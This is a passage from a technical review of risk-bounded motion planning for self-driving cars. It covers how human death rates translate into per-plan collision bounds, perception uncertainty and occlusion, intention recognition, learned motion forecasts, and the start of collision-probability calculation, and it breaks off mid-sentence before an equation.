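Most of these rules compare self-driving cars with human drivers, so the human death rate matters even where the law contains no number. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million miles in the United Kingdom, from official figures published in 2023 and 2022 respectively. It also cites a 2018 survey by Liu and colleagues, in which people would tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but the cars had to be a hundred times as safe for the risk to be broadly acceptable.

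The table puts these figures on the same scale as the EU's, assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour.

| Standard | Deaths per hour | Miles per death |
|---|---|---|
| Average US driving | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 74 million |
| Average UK driving | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 192 million |
| EU footnote | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| Four to five times as safe as US average | 0.8 to 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 296 to 370 million |
| A hundred times as safe as US average | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.4 billion |

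At this speed, the EU's figure is close to what the survey found tolerable if the comparison is with American roads, but it is only about 1.6 times better than the British average. The result also depends on speed. At 15 miles per hour, one death in ten million hours is one in 150 million miles, so a slow city shuttle could meet the EU figure and still kill more people per mile than the average British driver. A highway truck at 60 miles per hour would have to average 600 million miles per death to meet it.

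An average also mixes very different conditions. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. This difference is as large as the whole improvement that the survey's respondents found tolerable. They imagine a new car with the latest safety features driving on empty city streets in good weather. The human average includes snow, twilight, drunk drivers and 12-year-old cars, so the new car could easily beat it without its software driving any better than a person. Leaving drunk drivers out of the average makes the standard stricter, and they regard that as a decision for policymakers.

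They call a related problem a risk subsidy. Suppose self-driving cars have 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but only because all of them have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. A person driving the same new car might do better still. In data Goodall analyzed in 2023, early users of one driver-assistance feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off, although they still did much better than the national average. A fair test of the software would compare it with people driving equally well-equipped cars.

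Deaths are also too rare to show early on how robotaxis compare with human drivers. In 2023, robotaxi companies were reporting one to three million miles each. The average US driver would be expected to cause 0.04 deaths in three million miles. Koopman and Widen estimated that a meaningful comparison would take about a hundred times as many miles. Minor crashes provide evidence sooner, but using them to predict deaths requires an assumption about how often a crash is fatal. Koopman and Widen also warn that one faulty software update, or a power cut that turns off traffic signals, could cause a cluster of serious crashes across a whole fleet.

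### What a single figure can hide

Koopman and Widen argue that lowering the total number of road deaths is necessary but not enough. In their deliberately extreme example, self-driving cars halve road deaths, but every person they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. Koopman and Widen would also require that the cars not move risk onto vulnerable people, not drive negligently, follow the industry's own safety standards, satisfy regulators on specific hazards, and meet ethical and equity concerns.

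The objection to moving risk from one group to another applies even if nobody intends the shift. A car that often fails to recognize emergency crews at the roadside could have a good overall safety record while making their work more dangerous. Koopman and Widen expect the public to reject this, particularly if an affordable redesign would have prevented it. They quote Goodall's example of cars that kill 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians.

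Koopman and Widen base their argument about negligence on how courts judge human drivers. A court decides whether a driver ran a red light and killed someone, and the driver's clean record affects at most the punishment. They want the same standard for software, with the manufacturer held responsible.

One of their cases, based on a real robotaxi crash, resembles the earlier left-turn example. The robotaxi was turning across oncoming traffic at night as a speeding car approached in a turn-only lane. The robotaxi calculated that the other car would have to slow down and turn, but the car drove straight on. The robotaxi then stopped in its path, and the two collided. The company considered the other driver more at fault. Koopman and Widen think the turn was unduly risky because the robotaxi relied on a maneuver that the other driver had given no sign of making, and that it should have recognized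 the uncertainty and waited.

A risk-bounded planner is meant to do exactly that, provided that its forecast gives a realistic probability to speeding drivers ignoring the lane marking.

Counting only the crashes a fleet causes can also mislead. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that are hit from behind twice as often as human-driven cars, with the driver behind at fault every time. They want a fleet to do better than human drivers on both at-fault crashes and total crashes. Geisslinger's cautious simulated car, which stopped and was hit from behind, would do well on at-fault crashes but badly on total crashes.

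The best argument against extra conditions is that each one can lead to more deaths. Koopman and Widen cite Kalra and Groves, who in 2017 popularized the idea of putting self-driving cars on the road once they are 10% safer than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect. In Goodall's example, a regulator who rejects the car because of the 100 pedestrians forgoes a net saving of 900 lives. Koopman and Widen admit that a ban on shifting risk from one group to another may limit the safety benefit.

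This reply is strong where a manufacturer cannot protect the pedestrians without losing the benefit to occupants, but that will be uncommon. Fixing software that rolls through stop signs both lowers the total and removes the negligence, so a regulator who insists on the repair usually loses only the time it takes. The case for early deployment also depends on a net improvement, and nobody can measure early on whether there is one in deaths.

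A limit on each plan answers part of the objection, because a car with a working bound has to reject a reckless turn no matter how well it has driven before. Separate bounds for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles would address the shifting of risk from one group to another. The EU regulation already forbids giving people outside the car lower priority than its occupants. It also forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics, but it directs designers to consider how vulnerable each road user is, so separate bounds should be compatible with it.

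A collision bound does much less to prevent lawbreaking. Running a red light on an empty street at 3 a.m. may carry a collision risk far below 0.1%, so a planner with only that constraint would do it to save time. Designers have to add traffic rules separately, as Khonji and colleagues did in the high-level planner they proposed.

### From deaths per hour to risk per plan

The conversion from an hourly threshold to a single plan starts from one equation:

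$$\text{deaths per hour}=N\cdot\bar r\cdot q$$

N is the number of plans the car carries out in an hour, r̄ is their average probability of collision, and q is the average number of deaths per collision. If each plan lasts five seconds and the next begins when it ends, N is 720. The EU's threshold of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour then allows about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per plan, or one death in 7.2 billion plans.

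This would be the limit on collisions only if each one killed somebody. The table shows how the limit rises when collisions are less deadly. The values of q are assumptions chosen to show the range.

| Deaths per collision (q) | Collisions allowed per hour | Average risk allowed per five-second plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
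| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The right value of q depends on the maneuver. Clipping a parked van's mirror at walking pace almost never kills anyone, while hitting a cyclist at 50 km/h often does. A car that drives mostly in parking garages could have thousands of times as many collisions as a car on rural roads for the same number of deaths. So no single bound on collisions can match a threshold stated in deaths across all kinds of driving. A designer could set a different bound for each combination of speed and road user, or limit expected harm directly. But the Munich planner's harm formula doesn't give q, because it doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries.

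Many of the research examples use a bound of 0.1% per plan. If each of the 720 plans in an hour carried that much risk, the car would average 0.72 collisions an hour, or about one every 42 miles at 30 miles per hour. Its chance of getting through an hour without a collision would be about 49%. Even with only one death per 1,000 collisions, the 0.1% bound would allow 7,200 times the average risk that the EU figure allows.

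Most plans would use almost none of the risk the bound allows. The bound limits the risk of each plan, but the hourly total depends on the average risk across plans. A car following a well-marked lane with nobody nearby has a risk close to zero whether its bound is 0.1% or 10%.

The problem is the few plans in which taking a risk saves time. At the left turn, the ego vehicle waits until the calculated risk falls to 0.1% and then goes, so a contested turn can carry nearly all the risk the bound allows. If the car made five such turns an hour and the rest of its driving were perfectly safe, it would have 0.005 collisions an hour, or one every 200 hours. If one collision in 100 were fatal, that would be 5 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour, 500 times the EU figure.

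To meet that figure, the car would need a bound of 0.0002% on each of the five turns. If the oncoming car drives on, a collision follows half the time, so the ego vehicle could turn only once the probability of the other car driving on had dropped to four in a million. Few signs of slowing short of a full stop would justify such confidence, so the ego vehicle would usually wait for the other car to pass. A bound that strict also requires accurate forecasts of events with probabilities of a few in a million, which is hard to achieve with models built from recorded drives.

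A planner that ignores differences in risk below its bound would also be hard to defend under the main British criterion for acceptable risk, which Koopman and Widen say requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A small penalty on risk below the bound would help, and it would also lower the total risk per hour.

### When plans overlap

The figure of 720 assumes that the car finishes each plan before making another, but most planners replan much more often. A car that plans five seconds ahead and replans every half second makes 7,200 plans an hour and carries out only the first tenth of each. Adding up the risks of all 7,200 would count the same stretch of road up to ten times.

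Replanning often makes driving safer than the calculated risk of each plan would imply. Much of that risk lies toward the end of the plan, where the forecast is least certain. Suppose a plan includes a 0.08% chance of hitting a cyclist four seconds from now. Two seconds later, the car may see that the cyclist has stopped, or it can brake, so most of that risk never materializes. A plan with branches accounts for some of these reactions, but a single fixed path accounts for none, so its calculated risk tends to be too high.

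The opposite can also happen. A car might follow another too closely to save time, replanning every half second. Each plan has the car stay close for the next half second, at a 0.1% risk of collision, and then drop back to a safe distance, where the risk is zero. The car always replans before it drops back, and the new plan lets it stay close for another half second. Every plan meets the limit, but the expected number of collisions is 7,200 × 0.1% = 7.2 an hour, ten times the total for plans carried out in full.

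This worst case shows what a per-plan bound can guarantee over an hour. If the part of each plan that the car actually carries out has a risk of at most s, then over N replans

$$\Pr(\text{a collision during the hour})\le N\cdot s$$

A bound on the whole plan ensures only that s is no higher than Δ. A designer who wants a firm hourly limit can add a second constraint on the part of the plan carried out before the next replan. If the limit is 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour and the car replans 7,200 times an hour, an equal share for each replan is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹.

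The second constraint cannot replace the first. A car approaching a blind corner too fast may face no danger in the next half second but an unavoidable crash two seconds later. A limit on only the next half second would let the car continue until it was too late to brake. For the same reason, the planning horizon must be long enough to include the danger. The Munich planner, for example, had trouble overtaking with a one-second forecast.

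### Dividing a risk budget

Within one plan, the planner has to turn a limit on the whole into something it can check at each moment. The standard tool is the union bound, a rule of probability under which the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances:

$$\Pr(C_1\lor C_2\lor\dots\lor C_H)\le\Pr(C_1)+\Pr(C_2)+\dots+\Pr(C_H)$$

Here C₁ is a collision in the first time step, C₂ is a collision in the second, and so on. If a five-second plan has ten steps, each with a collision probability of at most 0.01%, the collision probability for the whole plan is at most 0.1%. The rule holds however the events depend on one another, so the planner doesn't have to calculate whether danger at one step makes danger at the next more likely.

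For small, independent risks, the sum is almost exact. Ten independent steps at 0.01% each sum to 0.1%, and the true total is 0.09996%. In traffic, however, risks at neighboring steps usually have the same cause. Suppose the ego vehicle's turn overlaps with the oncoming car's path for three steps, each with a 0.04% collision probability, and the only danger is that the other driver does not slow down. The sum is 0.12%, so the planner rejects the turn. If the three steps describe the same crash, the true probability is only 0.04%, which is well within the bound. The union bound never underestimates the total risk, but shorter time steps make it count the same danger more often, so the planner becomes more overcautious.

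Giving every step the same share wastes part of the budget as well. Consider a turn in which the car spends four steps approaching the oncoming lane with almost no risk, crosses it in two steps with a 0.03% risk each, and then drives away safely. The total is 0.06%, but equal shares of 0.01% would rule the turn out. The planner can instead choose the shares, written δ, subject to

$$\delta_1+\delta_2+\dots+\delta_H\le\Delta$$

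and give 0.04% to each of the two crossing steps. Ono and Williams call this risk allocation, and their racing driver does the same over a lap. Their algorithm starts from some division of the budget and finds the best path for it. It then takes risk away from steps that aren't using their share, gives it to steps where the limit is holding the path back, and repeats.

The same idea could apply to the plans a car makes in an hour, as it does to the steps in one plan. Dividing the EU's allowance equally gives a plan on an empty highway the same risk limit as one at a busy intersection, even though the intersection is riskier. A car could instead track the risk it has used, taking less on quiet roads so that it could take more where waiting causes the most delay. The hourly total would stay the same, and the car would hold up traffic less.

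However, this arrangement is hard to justify to the people around the car. A cyclist at the intersection would face a higher risk because the previous ten miles were empty, and the time saved would go to other people, mainly the passengers. The arrangement would also give the car credit for past good driving. Koopman and Widen object to such credit when a manufacturer uses a good safety record to defend a negligent turn. A designer can prevent this by keeping a fixed cap on the risk of every plan and using the hourly account only to tighten it, so that a car that has already taken several risks must be more careful for the rest of the hour.

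## From sensor data to a forecast of what other road users will do

All of these limits depend on probabilities that the car must estimate from camera, radar and lidar data. In the left-turn example, the perception system has to detect the oncoming car, and intention recognition then has to estimate what its driver intends to do, before the planner can evaluate the turn.

### Describing the oncoming car

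The ego vehicle's sensors detect something about 60 meters away in the opposite lane. The perception system has to estimate four things about it, and one estimate can be nearly certain while another is still in doubt. The figures in this table are made up to show what the estimates look like.

| Question | Form of the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is something there? | Existence probability | 97% |
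| What is it? | A probability for each class | 90% car, 8% van, 2% motorcycle |
| Where is it? | Best estimate and spread | 58.5 m away, give or take 0.45 m |
| How fast is it moving? | Best estimate and spread | 11 m/s, give or take 0.5 m/s |

Detectors sometimes report objects that don't exist. *Extended Existence Probability Using Digital Maps for Object Verification* (2020) therefore gives each object an existence probability alongside its class probabilities and motion. Suppose a detector reports a car 90% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't, and the starting probability that a car is there is 10%. One detection raises this to 67% and a second to 97%. If the detector then reports no car, the probability falls to 79%. A detector with a fixed cutoff would either report the car as certain or leave it out.

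A road user's class affects the forecast because a motorcycle can brake and swerve in ways a van cannot. If the most likely class keeps changing, the predicted path can change too, as happened before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

For position, the standard tool is the Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a new measurement and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. In one dimension, the update is

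$$\hat{x}=x_{\text{pred}}+K\,(z-x_{\text{pred}}),\qquad K=\frac{\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2+\sigma_z^2}$$

where z is the measurement and the σ terms are standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. If the filter predicts that the oncoming car is 58.9 meters away with a spread of 1 meter, and the laser scanner measures 58.4 meters with a spread of 0.5, then K is 0.8. The new estimate is 58.5 meters with a spread of about 0.45, which is better than either source alone.

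The same filter estimates speed, but takes longer to do so accurately. Two position measurements a tenth of a second apart, each with a 0.5-meter error, give a speed with an error of about 7 m/s. The filter needs a series of measurements, or a radar that measures speed directly, before it can distinguish a car that is slowing from one that isn't.

The software also has to match each measurement to a car. A detection two meters from a car's predicted position is a poor match if the uncertainty in that position is 20 centimeters, but a good one if it is three meters. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) divides the distance by the uncertainty and reports better tracking than when it compared how much the boxes around the objects overlapped. If several detections remain plausible, the software can use joint probabilistic data association, which *State Estimation*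 (2026) describes. This method updates the car's track with an average of the plausible detections, weighted by the probability that each belongs to the car. It is "joint" because it assigns the detections to all the cars together. *PKF* (2024) explains that if each car's track picks its detections separately, several tracks can end up following the same car.

An occupancy map divides the road into small cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied, so it can represent a fallen ladder even if the detector has no class for it. A cell the sensors have scanned and found empty might have a 1% probability, while one they cannot see might stay at 50%. A list of detected objects doesn't record this difference because it contains nothing for either cell. Khonji and colleagues point to a fast method that builds an occupancy map for moving obstacles from a few laser measurements, and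 suggest extending it to distinguish types of object.

### What the sensors cannot see

An oncoming van waiting to turn left can hide the lane behind it. If 30 meters of that lane are out of sight and traffic averages ten cars per kilometer, the expected number of hidden cars is 0.3, and the chance of at least one is about 26%. *Multi-Object Tracking using Poisson Multi-Bernoulli Mixture Filtering for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) uses a tracker that separately represents possible objects it has not yet detected, and gives the example of a truck blocking the view.

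Other planners place "phantom" vehicles in the hidden area and avoid everywhere those vehicles could reach. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that this keeps the car safe but overestimates the risk, so the car drives too cautiously. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, make the car less cautious with a plan that branches according to what the car sees next. If no one emerges from behind the van, the software can rule out some of the places where a hidden road user might have been. In a simulated scene, their planner drove less conservatively and still guaranteed that it would avoid collisions. Such a guarantee holds only if hidden road users move within the limits the planner assumes.

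Another vehicle or a roadside camera may be able to see behind the van. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) explains that it can share its raw measurements, the intermediate features its neural network has computed, or a list of the objects it has detected. An object list is the easiest for a person to check, but it leaves out faint evidence that the sender's detector rejected. Roadside sensors usually send object lists. *InfraOcc* (2026) provides real roadside data for mapping the whole space instead, including which parts are free.

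In *CoInfra* (2025), a light pole and signs hid a pedestrian from an autonomous shuttle at a roundabout, but roadside sensors detected the pedestrian. In the most demanding scenes, the vehicle's own sensors scored 33% to 46% on a measure of how complete its view was at critical moments. Adding the roadside sensors raised the score to 86% to 100%.

Messages between cars help much less when most cars can't send them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, replayed recorded traffic and scored the danger from blind spots by how long they lasted and by the distance and relative speed between road users. The table shows how much of the worst danger between vehicles remained as more vehicles shared what they detected.

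| Scene | 25% connected | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin intersection | 85% | 65% | 37% | 22% | 0% |
| Changchun intersection | 92% | 82% | 64% | 42% | 1% |
| Merging lane | 88% | 72% | 51% | 34% | 25% |

The score records only the worst blind spot affecting each road user, so one unconnected driver nearby can keep it high. This probably explains part of the slow start. In the merging lane, a quarter of the danger remains even when every vehicle is connected, because some vehicles are visible to nobody else. Wang and colleagues found that warnings sent to all vehicles, including those that cannot transmit, reduce the danger more at 25% participation than exchanges among connected vehicles do at 75%.

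These results assume that messages arrive instantly. A message that is 0.3 seconds old places a car traveling at 50 km/h about four meters behind its true position, so the ego vehicle has to widen the spread of its position estimate. It also has to recognize when several messages repeat the same detection. If two vehicles relay the same false detection and the ego vehicle treats their reports as independent, the existence probability in the earlier example rises to 97% when it should be 67%.

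### When perception gets it wrong

Perception errors are too frequent for a car to brake for every one. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that raises an alarm only when an error makes the self-driving car's current plan dangerous. Suppose the radar detects an oncoming car but the camera does not, and the software has relied on the camera. A separate fault detector detects the conflict, and the monitor compares the perceived scene, without the oncoming car, to a plausible scene that includes it.

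For each scene, the monitor samples 1,000 possible futures and gives each one a danger score based on the distance, relative speed and direction of the other road users. It then estimates

$$\Pr(B>\theta\mid A\le\theta)$$

where A is the score in the perceived scene, B is the score in the plausible scene, and θ is a level that 99% of the perceived futures stay below. In words, this is the probability that the plausible scene is dangerous when the perceived one looks normal. The alarm sounds if the monitor is at least 90% confident that this probability exceeds 90%.

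The researchers tested the monitor on 100 scenarios built from recorded driving, with missed objects, false objects, wrong speeds and similar faults added. The simulated car crashed in 24 of them. The researchers compared the monitor with one that uses the probability of collision and one that assumes everyone will move in the worst possible way. The counts for these two alternatives were calculated from their published scores. F1 combines missed crashes and false alarms into one number, with 1 as the best possible.

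| Monitor | Crashes flagged (of 24) | False alarms (of 76) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of scenes | 22 | 5 | 0.86 |
| Collision probability | 22 | 57 | 0.43 |
| Worst case | 23 | 71 | 0.39 |

The comparison gave warning an average of 4.72 seconds before the crash, though half of the warnings came about three seconds or less before it. Antonante and colleagues attribute its advantage to measuring only the danger that the error adds. The alternatives also raised alarms when a scene was risky for some other reason, such as a correctly detected car cutting in.

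The test was easier than real driving for all three monitors, because the researchers created the plausible scenes by adding a little noise to the true positions. On the road, another program would have to find the fault and reconstruct the scene, which it can do only if at least one component is correct. If neither camera nor radar detects a cyclist, there is no conflict between them to detect. The result also isn't a collision probability that a planner could compare with its bound, because it doesn't account for how likely the plausible scene is.

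### Building a library of maneuvers

After perception detects and locates a car, intention recognition estimates what its driver is doing. Khonji and colleagues adopted a method from MIT that condenses recordings of people performing each maneuver into a probabilistic flow tube.

The recordings differ in length because some people drive faster or brake later. An algorithm called dynamic time warping stretches and compresses them until corresponding moments line up. At each aligned step i, the software then computes the average position and the spread around it:

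$$\mu_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_i^{(n)},\qquad \Sigma_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(x_i^{(n)}-\mu_i\big)\big(x_i^{(n)}-\mu_i\big)^{\top}$$

Here x is a position on the road, N is the number of recordings, and the covariance Σ describes how widely the positions spread in each direction. Suppose that two seconds after coming into view, three drivers who continued straight had covered 20, 22 and 24 meters, and three who slowed had covered 13, 15 and 17. At that step, the "continuing" tube has an average of 22 meters and the "slowing" tube an average of 15, both with a standard deviation of 2. If the oncoming car has covered 17.7 meters by then, that position is about four times as likely under the "slowing" bell curve as under the "continuing" one.

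Robotics researchers still use the same idea. *Learning from Demonstration via Spatiotemporal Tubes for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2026) aligns human demonstrations in time and learns from them a tube that is narrow where a task needs precision and wide where it allows variation.

Alignment removes timing differences that matter in traffic. If two drivers brake in exactly the same way but one starts half a second later, alignment makes their recordings almost identical and the tube narrow. On the road, they could be more than five meters apart at the same moment if they approached at 11 m/s. A planner that has to predict where the oncoming car will be in two seconds should include that difference in the spread.

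A single tube can also average incompatible behavior. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight through it. In their 2022 work on intersections, Khonji and colleagues used an algorithm to group unlabeled recordings and built a tube for each group. When a tube becomes too wide, the software regroups the recordings. Because the algorithm finds the groups, no one has to decide in advance which maneuvers exist.

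### Weighing the maneuvers

Bayes' rule turns the tubes into probabilities. For two maneuvers, it is easiest to write in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{continuing}\mid o_1,\dots,o_n)}{P(\text{slowing}\mid o_1,\dots,o_n)}=\frac{P(\text{continuing})}{P(\text{slowing})}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(o_i\mid\text{continuing})}{p(o_i\mid\text{slowing})}$$

The first factor on the right is the odds before the ego vehicle observes anything. Each observation o then multiplies those odds by the ratio of its likelihoods under the two tubes. If both maneuvers are equally likely at first and every observation is four times as likely under the slowing tube as under the other, the probabilities change as follows.

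| Observations | Continuing | Slowing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 94.1% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 0.39% | 99.61% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 99.90% |

With the bound and crash probability used earlier, the ego vehicle may turn once the probability of "continuing" is at most 0.2%, which happens at the fifth observation. The number of observations needed also depends on the starting odds. If nine out of ten oncoming drivers at this intersection continue, the probability is still 0.87% after five observations and takes seven to fall below 0.2%.

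The calculation treats each observation as independent evidence, but observations a tenth of a second apart are strongly correlated. One brief lift off the accelerator produces a series of positions that all look like slowing. If five observations contain only as much information as two independent ones, the probability of continuing should be 5.9%, about 60 times the calculated 0.10%. The filter's probabilities become extreme too quickly, so the planner receives a miscalibrated forecast. One remedy is to discount the evidence by counting each observation as 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, which would delay the turn from the fifth observation to the ninth.

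The MIT recognizer built by Huang and colleagues has a weakness: it multiplies the fit of successive positions as if they were independent. Most of its mistakes at the left turn involved cars that drove straight on. Their recorded positions were close together for a while, which made slowing look more likely.

Even so, in 2019 it picked the correct maneuver 96.19% of the time at the left turn and 98.5% in a lane-change test. Its average error in predicting final positions was 2.02 meters at the turn, forecasting 4.8 seconds ahead, and 2.23 meters in the lane-change test. Lane changes are easier to recognize because the car moves sideways, but a wrong guess sends the forecast in the opposite direction. Huang's 2019 master's thesis, *Safe intention-aware maneuvering of autonomous vehicles*, added an estimate of driving style, such as careful or aggressive. The extended system identified the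 style correctly in 89.89% of cases and the maneuver in 98.9%, with an average position error of 2.12 meters.

All of these tests took place in simulation. For the 2019 paper, people drove the other car by remote control with a steering wheel and pedals, and the recognizer received that car's exact position. The accuracy figures measure only how often the maneuver rated most likely was correct. They don't show how often a maneuver assigned a probability of 0.2% happened, and the planner relies on those probabilities being accurate.

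To save time, Huang and colleagues set the probability of very unlikely developments to zero. At the left turn, they used a cutoff of 0.01%, which removed about 90% of the possible states. If ten discarded developments each led to a crash, their combined probability could be almost 0.1%, which is the planner's entire risk bound. The EU's figure implied a far stricter bound of 0.0002% for a contested turn, and a single discarded development that led to a crash could exceed that many times over.

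### What learned predictors do now

Large neural networks have since replaced hand-built maneuver libraries in most leading motion predictors. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of such networks at the robotaxi company Waymo. The networks take in five seconds of history and forecast the next 11 seconds for eight road users together. Each network breaks movement into small standard steps and generates them one after another, much as a language model generates words. Each new step depends on the earlier steps of all eight road users, so a single forecast can show one car yielding while another goes.

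The researchers trained these networks on 447,000 hours of human driving. As they used more computing power for training, prediction errors fell steadily, and the networks they then adapted to drive in simulation failed less often. They counted both causing a collision and making much more or much less progress than the human driver as failures, so the failure count doesn't isolate the effect on safety.

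Forecasting models estimate probabilities by sampling many possible futures and grouping similar ones. For one set of measurements, Baniodeh and colleagues drew 64 futures and reduced them to 12. With 64 samples, the smallest nonzero estimate is 1.6%, which is too coarse for a bound of 0.1%. The researchers also tried up to 1,024 samples, which improved the forecasts, but 1,024 samples would still miss an event with a true probability of 0.1% about 36% of the time.

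The usual accuracy scores are more lenient than they look. *PanguMotion* (2026) explains that researchers score either the single most likely forecast or the best of six. The best-of-six score shows whether any of the six forecasts was right, but the planner has no way to identify that forecast in advance.

*Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that won Waymo's 2025 challenge for predicting road users who interact. The best of its six joint forecasts ended an average of 1.69 meters from the true positions, and in 37.8% of cases none of the six was close enough to count as correct. For single road users on another benchmark, Argoverse 2, the error was 1.26 meters after six seconds and the miss rate was 14%. These figures cannot be compared directly with MIT's 2.02 meters. Real city traffic is much harder to predict than a simulated choice between two maneuvers,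 but scoring only the best of six forecasts is much more lenient than scoring a single forecast.

A risk-bounded planner also needs the probability of each predicted future. Zhou and colleagues give each of their six forecasts a confidence score but don't require the scores to add up to 1, because they consider the ranking sufficient for planning. A ranking may be enough for a planner that compares options by a weighted cost, but not for one that must keep collision risk below 0.1%. If "slowing" scores 0.8 and "continuing" 0.3, the scores show that slowing is more likely, but the chance of continuing could be 27%, 3% or 0.03%.

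The probabilities of different futures are hard to learn from driving recordings because each recording shows only one of the things a driver might have done. Many training methods improve only the forecast closest to the recorded outcome, which can leave a network with several nearly identical forecasts and unreliable scores for ranking them. Zhou and colleagues generate the forecasts one after another, so that later ones can cover possibilities the earlier ones missed. This makes the forecasts more varied and better ranked, but a planner would still have to convert their scores into probabilities.

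### Forecasts that a person can read

Nobody can easily trace why one of these networks predicts that an oncoming car will slow. *GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) instead uses decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions. For each exit a driver could take, a tree checks the car's lane, speed, angle and distance from other traffic. Bayes' rule then combines the trees' outputs with how often drivers take each exit.

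In one case at a German T-junction, the tree starts with a probability of 0.5 that a car will go straight on. It multiplies this by 1.97 because the car is in the correct lane for that, and by 0.30 because the car is angled to the left. The result is about 0.29, so the car is probably turning despite its lane. An engineer can follow every step and dispute either factor.

The trees are also simple enough for a program to check mathematically. Brewitt and colleagues proved that, at this junction, the tree always gives a car in the straight-on lane a probability above 20% of going straight on. When they tried to prove that going straight on was always the most likely outcome, the program found a counterexample in which the car had stopped far from the junction and was angled to the left. They concluded that the tree's prediction was right in that case.

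The researchers trained separate trees for each of four test sites. The trees were about as accurate as a neural network trained for the same task at two sites and slightly less accurate at the other two. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) instead trains one tree for each type of exit, so the same trees can work at junctions that were not in the training data and in places where part of the road is hidden.

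Inverse planning is another readable method. The software plans the best route to each possible exit from where the observed car started and from where it is now, and treats an exit as less likely if the driver's actions have made the route to it worse. Most people would accept an explanation such as "She would not have slowed here if she were going straight on." But in Brewitt and colleagues' comparison, inverse planning was the only method too slow for real-time use. At the worst site, it also failed to find any route to the true exit in about 10% of samples and gave that exit a probability of zero, which would lead a planner relying on the forecast to ignore any danger from the car taking that exit.

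Inferring the oncoming driver's goal in a readable form isn't enough to plan the left turn, however. The driver may want to go straight on and still slow down to let the ego vehicle pass. The planner must also predict whether the driver will yield, which depends partly on what the ego vehicle does.

### Drivers who react

In the MIT left-turn test, the other car chose at random between continuing and slowing, whatever the ego vehicle did. Most public benchmarks similarly score forecasts that ignore the ego vehicle's plan, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025). Real drivers often slow when a car starts to turn in front of them. A planner that ignores this may wait indefinitely for a gap.

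Assuming too much cooperation is more dangerous than assuming too little. *Contingencies from Observations* (2021) warns that a planner can become overconfident if it treats other road users' movements as its own to choose, for example by assuming that an oncoming driver will brake whenever the plan requires it. It proposes that a car turning across traffic edge into the intersection to see whether the oncoming driver yields, then turn or wait. Edging forward gives the car information but also carries some risk, which has to count toward the bound.

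Several newer predictors therefore take the ego vehicle's plan as an input and make a separate forecast for each candidate plan. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), the network forecast that another car would go first if the ego vehicle yielded and would wait if the ego vehicle went first. In some cases, though, the other car's predicted path barely changed with the ego vehicle's plan, and the forecast showed a collision. The planner in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) scores each candidate path by how others would probably respond to it.

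When a forecast depends on the self-driving car's plan, it must not let other drivers react to something that hasn't happened yet. If two plans are identical for the first second and differ only afterward, the forecasts for that first second should be identical too. Otherwise, an oncoming car might start braking in the forecast because the self-driving car will turn a second later, and the turn would look safer than it is. *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) calls this requirement causal consistency and notes that a predictor can violate it unless its designers take care.

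Recorded driving can create the same false confidence in another way. People mostly turn left after the oncoming driver has made room, so in the recordings, turning and yielding go together. A network trained on them may forecast that the other driver will yield whenever the ego vehicle plans to turn, even if that driver has shown no sign of slowing. Few recordings show people taking the risk of turning before the other driver makes room, so the network has little data from which to learn what happens when they do.

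## Calculating the probability that a maneuver ends in a collision

In the left-turn example, the probability of a collision was one-half if the oncoming car drove on. The planner has to calculate that probability quickly for every plan it considers, using the ego vehicle's planned path and the forecast for the other car. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Risk Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Learned Models of Agent Futures*, point out that a one-second delay is often acceptable in other robots but not in a car traveling at 20 m/s.

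### One moment of the turn

At any moment, the plan gives the ego vehicle's position, and the forecast gives a cloud of possible positions for the other car, densest where that car is most likely to be. A common trick is to shrink the other car to a point and enlarge the ego vehicle's outline to make up for it. The cars touch when the point lies inside the enlarged outline, so the probability of collision at time t is the share of the cloud that falls inside:

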